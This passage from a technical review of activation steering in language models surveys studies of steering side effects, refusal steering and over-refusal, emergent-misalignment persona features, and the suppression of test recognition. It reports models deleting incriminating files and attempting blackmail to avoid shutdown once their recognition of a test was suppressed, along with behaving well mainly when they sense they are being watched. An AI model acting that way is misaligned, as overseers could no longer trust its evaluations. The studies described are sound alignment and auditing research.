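The abortion feature changed answers about immigration more than the immigration feature did. The gender feature increased both gender bias and age bias, with a larger effect on age bias, although its label might suggest it would reduce bias. As with the "primary" feature in Gemma, the label was a poor predictor of the effect.

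Some side effects were beneficial. Raising a feature for multiple perspectives to a factor of 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3 per cent and the age bias score by 17 per cent, without reducing accuracy on the bias test. In preliminary tests, prompts on abortion and immigration had off-target effects comparable to those of the features. Some of these off-target effects may therefore come from how the model connects political opinions, so a better steering vector would not necessarily remove them. The researchers sampled only ten answers per question, so the smaller changes could be noise.

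O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a more serious side effect. They wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft, to refuse more dangerous requests. They recorded which SAE features were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, which left fewer than 100 candidates. They then clamped these features on 250 test questions and found the one that raised refusals most consistently. They left the SAE's reconstruction error in place, so that error can't account for the damage.

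The values in the table are percentages. The system prompt advised the model to consider safety before answering. The multi-turn attacks are attempts to lead a model into a harmful answer over several messages.

| | Unsteered | System prompt | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Safe requests refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
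| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

With the feature clamped to 10, refusals of safe requests rose slightly more than refusals of unsafe ones. Some increase was to be expected, but the model also did unexpectedly worse on general knowledge and mathematics. It never refused a benchmark question, so the feature must have damaged its answers in some other way. Clamping to 12 removed about three quarters of the model's margin over the 25 per cent that guessing would score on MMLU. The usable range was again narrow, because the output mostly began to change only at clamp values above 10.

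The system prompt stopped more multi-turn attacks on average than either steering setting and left the benchmark scores almost unchanged. But it was much weaker on single unsafe requests, and it made the model refuse 55.2 per cent of a second set of safe requests, such as how to kill a Python process. The steered model refused 36.4 or 45.6 per cent of these, depending on the setting. The experiment covers one feature at layer 6 of one small model. O'Brien and colleagues chose that layer because the SAE trained best there, not because steering worked best. A different layer or feature might have done less damage.

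Aggregate scores can hide the side effects of steering. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares pretrained and fine-tuned models that are steered to reduce social stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. A single overall measure did not reveal this.

### Predicting side effects before steering

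Testing every feature on several benchmarks would take a lot of compute. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (June 2026), Duan investigated whether statistics that are quick to compute could identify the features with fewer side effects before any steering. Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models, adding each feature's decoder vector at the last token with a coefficient of 1.

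Stability is the average over contexts of

|cos(Δ_i, Δ̄)|

where Δ_i is the change in the output scores in context i and Δ̄ the average change. A value of 1 means that the feature always changes the output along the same line. Collateral is the number of SAE features in a later layer whose activation changes by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the output.

The statistics follow from the same first-order reasoning as above. Adding d changes a later feature by roughly the dot product of d with that feature's gradient, so a decoder vector that points in a similar direction to many others should disturb more features. Duan calls this crowding. Other statistics measure how often the feature is active, which features are active with it, and how strongly its decoder vector directly affects the output tokens. A linear regression then predicts stability and collateral from these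 statistics.

The predictions were more accurate than those based only on how often or how strongly a feature is active. For collateral, the rank correlation between predicted and measured values ranged from 0.38 in Gemma 2 2B to 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B. Duan then ranked features that were not used to fit the regression and steered on new texts with 25 to 32 features from each end of the ranking.

| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Collateral, predicted clean | Collateral, predicted messy |
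|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The differences in stability and collateral were both statistically significant in GPT-2, but only the stability difference was significant in Pythia, and only the collateral difference was significant in Gemma and Llama. In Llama, the screening reduced collateral by about a quarter. The best single predictor also varied by model. It was crowding in GPT-2, while in Llama the direct effect on output tokens best predicted collateral. A user with a new model would therefore have to steer with a few hundred features first to fit the regression.

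Stability is low in Gemma and Llama, at about 0.2, even among the features that Duan's method picked as clean, so a feature's effect in one context has little in common with its average effect. A coefficient of 1 is also probably far below what visible steering requires, and in GPT-2 the advantage in collateral effects had already weakened at 2. It is unknown whether the screening would have prevented the MMLU losses that O'Brien and colleagues found, since the number of disturbed features is only a proxy for lost ability.

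### Steering only when a condition is met

Conditional steering changes the activations only when a test shows that the input needs it. For example, the program might take the dot product of the activations with a direction for harmful requests and add the steering vector only if the result exceeds a threshold. Anthropic suggests a version for SAEs that changes one feature only when another is active. Lu and colleagues' method for keeping a model near its usual character is also conditional.

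O'Brien and colleagues mention earlier work that proposed conditional steering after finding that a refusal vector reduced general performance, but they didn't test it. Their numbers allow a rough estimate of what it could gain. Suppose a detector recognises 90 per cent of unsafe requests and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones, and that clamping to 10 has its average effect on whatever the detector flags. Then

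- refusals of unsafe requests would be 58.3 + 0.9 × (90.7 − 58.3) ≈ 87 per cent
- refusals of safe requests would be 6.0 + 0.05 × (40.6 − 6.0) ≈ 8 per cent

compared with 91 and 41 per cent when the feature is always clamped. Nearly all the benefit would remain, and most of the cost would go. This is arithmetic and not a measurement, and it depends entirely on the detector. Jailbreaks that hide a harmful request from the model might hide it from the detector too.

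A condition limits when the vector is applied but doesn't change the vector, so the refusal feature would still damage the model's reasoning on every request the detector flags. This damage matters little if the right answer is a refusal, but it would matter a great deal for a vector meant to make long answers more truthful.

### Adjusting the strength and steering fewer numbers

Clamping is the simplest way to adjust the coefficient to the input, since it adds less where the feature is already active. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, clamping produced more mentions of the tower than adding a fixed multiple of the vector, with no loss of fluency. *AxBench* had found the reverse on Gemma models, so the benefit may depend on the model or the concept.

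Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, vary the strength and also steer only a few of the numbers in each activation. Their method, AUSteer, starts from the fact that multiplying a vector x by a matrix W is the same as adding up the columns of W, each weighted by one number in x:

Wx = Σ x_i · W_i

Changing a single x_i changes how much of the column W_i the model adds. An attention head's output passes through such a matrix into the residual stream, so changing one component of that output is activation addition along W_i.

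1. Run the model on pairs of correct and incorrect answers and record each x_i.
2. For each x_i, count the share of pairs in which it is higher for the correct answer and the share in which it is lower. The larger share is its score.
3. Keep at most 100 of the highest-scoring numbers in the whole model.
4. While the model runs, replace each of these with x_i + γ_i·x_i. The factor γ_i is the score times a global strength, with a minus sign if the number is usually lower for correct answers.

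The shift is proportional to x_i, so it varies with the input. With γ_i = 0.5, an activation of 4 rises by 2 and an activation of 0.2 rises by 0.1.

The rule can go wrong for negative activations because the counts in step 2 do not reflect whether the activations are negative. Suppose x_i is −2 for correct answers and −3 for incorrect ones. Because x_i is higher for correct answers, γ_i is positive. If γ_i is 0.5, the update turns −2 into −3, the value for an incorrect answer. The method's results suggest that such errors are not frequent enough to cancel the benefit, or that the tuning avoids them.

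An experiment on one attention head of Llama 2 7B Chat motivated the approach. The unsteered model answered 70.5 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Steering the whole head with SADI, an earlier adaptive method, raised this to 73.7 per cent, and steering just one of the head's 128 numbers raised it to 74.5 per cent. Steering some of the other numbers lowered accuracy. Feng and colleagues tried 32 of the numbers, every fourth one, so the best result will look good partly by luck.

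The main comparison is more informative because it separates the two ideas. The table gives the average accuracy of Gemma 2 9B on five tests of common sense and arithmetic.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No steering | 78.21 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition, 3,584 numbers | 81.11 |
| AUSteer on randomly chosen numbers | 79.08 |
| AUSteer with a fixed shift | 82.05 |
| AUSteer with the same γ for every chosen number | 83.04 |
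| AUSteer | 83.96 |

With the same selection method, scaling the shift to the input instead of adding a constant raised the score by 1.91 points, which is direct evidence that a fixed shift is a limitation. The gain from steering fewer numbers is harder to isolate. AUSteer with a fixed shift scored 0.94 points above Contrastive Activation Addition, but the two methods also intervene in different parts of the model.

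On Qwen3-8B, the newest of the study's three main models, accuracy rose from 78.64 without steering to 80.63 with Contrastive Activation Addition and 83.21 with the version of AUSteer that performed better on that model. Feng and colleagues tuned the steering strength and the number of activations steered for each task.

The AUSteer paper describes its method as less intrusive because it changes at most 100 numbers. That count does not measure side effects, and steering with a single SAE feature was enough to halve Phi-3 Mini's accuracy on MMLU. In the paper's human evaluation, AUSteer's answers scored 0.1 to 0.2 points higher than SADI's for text quality on a five-point scale. The main experiments measure how well AUSteer improves the tasks it was tuned for, but testing its side effects would require measuring performance on other tasks.

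## Steering as an experiment on what a model represents

Researchers also steer a model to test whether it uses the information that a probe can read from its activations. Suppose two numbers in an activation are both 1 when the text is in Spanish and 0 otherwise, and later layers use only the first. A probe can identify Spanish text perfectly from either number. Changing the numbers one at a time shows which one the model uses, because only changes to the first affect the output.

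Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the part of its activations that represents "Spanish" for one that represents "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence the researchers had inserted. Across eight passages, the name of the language was about equally easy to read from the activations in every task, so reading the activations alone could not have shown which tasks depended on that representation.

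The vectors in this experiment come from averaged gradients. For each layer, the researchers computed how a small change in an activation affects the final activations at the same and later positions, then averaged the result over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J. If u is a token's unembedding vector, the vector for that token is Jᵀu. Adding it makes the model more likely, on average, to write the token now or later. The method needs backward passes but no optimisation in the sense used here, because it doesn't fit anything.

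If an activation h contains an amount a of the "Spanish" vector and b of the "French" one, the swap is

h' = h + (b − a)·v_Spanish + (a − b)·v_French

The swap is activation addition with two vectors and a coefficient that depends on the input. With a = 3 and b = 0.5, it subtracts 2.5 times the first vector and adds 2.5 times the second.

Zou and colleagues call removing a direction termination. If removing it changes nothing, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

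### What else could explain the effect

A change in behaviour after steering is evidence about the concept only if the experiment rules out duller explanations.

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Any disturbance of that size would have the same effect | Random or unrelated vectors of equal length |
| Steering broke the text, and the grader misread the result | A limit on the share of incoherent answers |
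| The vector contains the behaviour as well as the concept | A vector made without reference to the behaviour |
| The researchers tried many vectors and kept the lucky ones | New prompts or new models |

Gurnee and colleagues ran into the third problem with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Swapping the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. This suggests that the model first works out the animal and then its number of legs, but the "spider" vector might simply contain some "8". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Over a set of such prompts, swapping the unstated intermediate concept worked about 17 per cent of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answer, so the model seems to use the concept before it has computed the answer. On 50 such questions,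 replacing the intermediate concept with another of the same kind produced the matching answer 70 per cent of the time.

A random vector of the same length as the steering vector is a limited control, because the two can disturb the model by very different amounts. In GPT-2-XL, Turner and colleagues' random vectors were a serious disturbance, changing next-token probabilities more than their anger vector did. In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the next MLP layer responds to different directions. In the middle layers, its response to their token vectors rose to about ten times its response to random directions of the same length, so a random vector can disturb the model much less one layer later. Random SAE features are a somewhat better choice, but the MLP layer responded to the half least aligned with the token vectors about as weakly as it did to random directions.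 The strictest control would be an unrelated vector that changes the output as much as the vector under test.

### Features behind emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They then looked for its cause with an SAE of 2.1 million features, trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o.

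1. Run the original model and the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts, and rank the features by how much fine-tuning raised their activation.
2. Take the top 1,000 and steer the original model with each, adding a multiple of the decoder vector at every token.
3. For the most effective features, adjust the strength so that at most 10 per cent of answers are incoherent, and keep the ten that produce the most misalignment.
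4. Subtract the same vectors in the fine-tuned models.

Adding the ten features made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The researchers named the strongest feature "toxic persona" because it is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the model answer like a comic villain. Several of the other features are active on sarcasm or satire.

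Picking ten features out of 1,000 by their effect favours those that scored well by chance. But the same ten worked across several fine-tuned models, and subtracting them is a partly independent check. The features also had different effects. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not false statements, whereas a satire feature did produce false statements. If steering had merely broken GPT-4o's safety training, the features would probably have had similar effects.

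The toxic persona feature's activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others without any steering. It rose when as little as 5 per cent of the training data was bad, even though the models still scored zero on the misalignment test at that level. However, the ten features don't fully explain the effect, because no single feature produced quite the same pattern of misbehaviour as any fine-tuned model.

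Further fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of the misalignment, so Wang and colleagues did not need steering to repair the model. Steering helped them identify what the bad training had changed. They report that the SAE was a faster way to find this than simpler kinds of representation engineering. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) has since applied the same two-way design to Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with publicly released SAEs, again with a 10 per cent limit on incoherent answers.

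### Suppressing the recognition of a test

When a model behaves well in a safety test but also writes that the situation looks like a test, its developer can't tell whether it would behave as well in real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report released with the model in 2025, describes using steering to investigate this. The researchers subtracted vectors linked to recognising a test and measured whether the model misbehaved more.

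The researchers used 14 vectors. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Four of these ten had become more active on such tests during training. The remaining four vectors each came from a single contrast pair, much as in ActAdd. One was the activation at the last token of "The following is a fictional scenario." minus the activation for the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". The researchers steered at every token and discarded garbled answers.

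The main test had 100 prompts in which the model could do something unethical, such as deleting evidence against itself. The table gives the results for this test and two others, with the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, vectors subtracted | Claude Sonnet 4, misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical opportunities | Over 80 per cent | 0 | 0 to 9 per cent, depending on the vector | About 11 per cent |
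| Research sabotage | 100 per cent | 0 | Up to a few per cent | Over 40 per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10 per cent | 0 | 0 | Not given |

On the main evaluation, every vector made the model mention a test less often, but only some led to misaligned actions. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. These also reduced mentions of a test, though by less, and led to no misaligned actions. This is fairly good evidence that general damage to the model doesn't explain the result for the SAE features. The evidence is weaker for the contrast vectors, because they were not scaled to a common length and the random features don't match them in size.

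A vector might also mix recognising a test with behaving ethically. Anthropic can't rule this out but considers it less likely, since the contrast pairs don't mention good or bad conduct. In one example, the steered model did its routine work and then deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. The researchers suggest that steering may have put the model into a mode in which it takes every available action, or may have made its reasoning somewhat worse.

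Gurnee and colleagues later ran a similar test with their token vectors. In their scenario, the model has access to company emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. They removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" from the middle layers at every token, and ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each. The model stated that it was in a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs, up from none.

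This experiment mainly compares the steered model with the unmodified one, so it rules out general damage from steering less well than the system card's comparison with random features. But the two experiments found effects of similar size using different kinds of vector. In both, the model usually still behaved well after it stopped mentioning a test, so recognising the test seems to explain some, but not most, of its good behaviour.

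It would help to try the method on a model for which the right answer is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes work with models that Hua and his colleagues trained to act differently during evaluations. If suppressing such a model's recognition of a test works, the model should behave during the test in the way it normally does only outside tests.

The problem persists in newer models. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentions being tested much more often than earlier models did, and that tests seem largely distinguishable from real use in its internal representations. The effects on behaviour have so far been modest.

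### Asking a model about an injected concept

The experiments above tested whether steering changed a model's behaviour. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) instead tested whether Claude models could detect the steering. He told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its activations, added a steering vector in some trials, and asked whether it noticed one. He made the vectors from contrast pairs. For example, he subtracted the activations on ordinary text from those on text in capitals, and when he added the resulting vector, the model reported something related to loudness or shouting.

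If a model is asked what it is thinking about while a vector for "love" is added to its activations, it may answer "love" only because the vector makes that word likely. Asking whether it detects an injected thought makes this explanation less plausible, because the vector does not directly promote the answer "yes". Lindsey also required the model to report the injection before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

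Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the commercially released models claimed to detect one. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiment does not directly show that a model internally represents "a thought about love" rather than just love. The models may also have invented details in their replies, such as a remark that the thought felt overly intense.

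Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, later repeated the experiment on large open models and found that the models could report an anomaly without reliably naming the injected concept. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Sonnet 4.5 seems to have a default guess too. When Gurnee and colleagues made its reply begin with a claim to have detected a thought, the most likely next word was "elephant". After they injected the token vector for "lightning" into the user's message, the most likely next word was "lightning".

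They also tested which parts of the model carry the information. When they injected their token vectors, the model named the concept in 54 per cent of trials. Switching off the 1 per cent of attention heads that pass such vectors on most faithfully reduced the rate to 9 per cent. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce it.

Training also affects the result. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that detection was strongest when the model played the assistant character it had learned in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat model. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) trained a 7-billion-weight model to report injections, and the model then correctly named "volcano", a concept it had not seen in that training. So a small model can learn to identify some injected vectors, but this ability is much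 narrower than introspection in the ordinary sense.

### States the model does not reach by itself

The most serious objection to all these experiments is that a large added vector may put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. The effect would then show how later layers respond to that state, which may be quite different from how they respond to ordinary text. The injection experiments give this objection some support. If a model can report that something is wrong with its activations but can't identify what, its later layers presumably distinguish the injected activations from ordinary ones.

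A small example shows how steering could mislead. Let v have length 1, and suppose a neuron in a later layer computes

ReLU(v·h − 5)

On ordinary text, v·h lies between 0 and 3, so the neuron is always off. Adding 10·v raises v·h to between 10 and 13, and the neuron's output becomes 5 to 8. If this neuron promotes misaligned answers, steering with v will produce them, although the model never uses v this way without steering.

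A random vector of length 10 at right angles to v leaves the neuron off. This control would therefore show no effect, but the conclusion about normal use would still be wrong. A comparison with random vectors can show that an effect depends on the direction of the steering vector, but not that it occurs at the strengths found in ordinary text.

Weaker interventions address the objection more directly. In the example, adding 2·v would change nothing, so the researcher would learn that the effect depends on an unnatural strength. Swapping two concepts also helps, because it only exchanges amounts that the activation already contains. Gurnee and colleagues got the expected answer in 76 of 192 swaps at normal strength and 101 of 192 at double strength, so most of the effect was already present at normal strength. Removing a direction is usually milder than subtracting a large multiple of it,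 which can push the activation far past zero along that direction.

Even a mild change can create an unnatural combination of text and activations. For example, the activations might represent a Spanish passage as French, or lose every trace of "fake" while the model reads an obviously artificial scenario.

Another reply is to look for the same relationship without steering. Anthropic did this with an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved and didn't mention tests often enough to allow a comparison. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of the 100 main prompts. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the activations of four of the SAE features predicted which were misaligned slightly better than chance. When the researchers used only the activations on the prompt, before the model had written anything, the predictions were weaker but still better than chance. The features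 therefore probably play some part in normal behaviour, though Anthropic considers it small.

This kind of evidence is much stronger for emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning raised the toxic persona feature in every misaligned model that Wang and colleagues examined, so steering the original model with that feature moves it in a direction that training can also move it. Subtracting the feature from a fine-tuned model, at a moderate strength, moves the activations back towards their original values, so the objection is weaker there.

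When steering experiments and the model's ordinary activations both suggest that a feature influences a behaviour, the simplest explanation is that the model normally uses that feature to produce the behaviour, though the feature could act through different layers during steering than during ordinary processing.

### Why a poor means of control can be a good test

None of these audits used a vector trained to produce the behaviour in question. Such a vector might control the model better, but training could build the result into it. A vector derived from the words "fake" and "fictional" was not trained to affect blackmail, so if removing it leads to blackmail, the link between recognising a test and declining to blackmail must come from the model. Wang and colleagues chose their features by their effect on behaviour, but the dictionary containing those features was not trained to produce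 that effect.

Prompting is a poor substitute for steering here, although it usually controls a model better. A developer could add a sentence saying the scenario is real, but the model might treat that sentence as another sign of a test. Steering avoids this problem because it leaves the scenario's text unchanged.

A steering experiment can also be informative when its effect is small or unreliable. Steering made Sonnet 4.5 attempt blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with 0 for the unmodified model. That rate is too low to be much use to someone trying to cause blackmail, but it matters for an audit because it shows that the model's restraint depended partly on recognising the test, which could not be seen from the unmodified model's behaviour.
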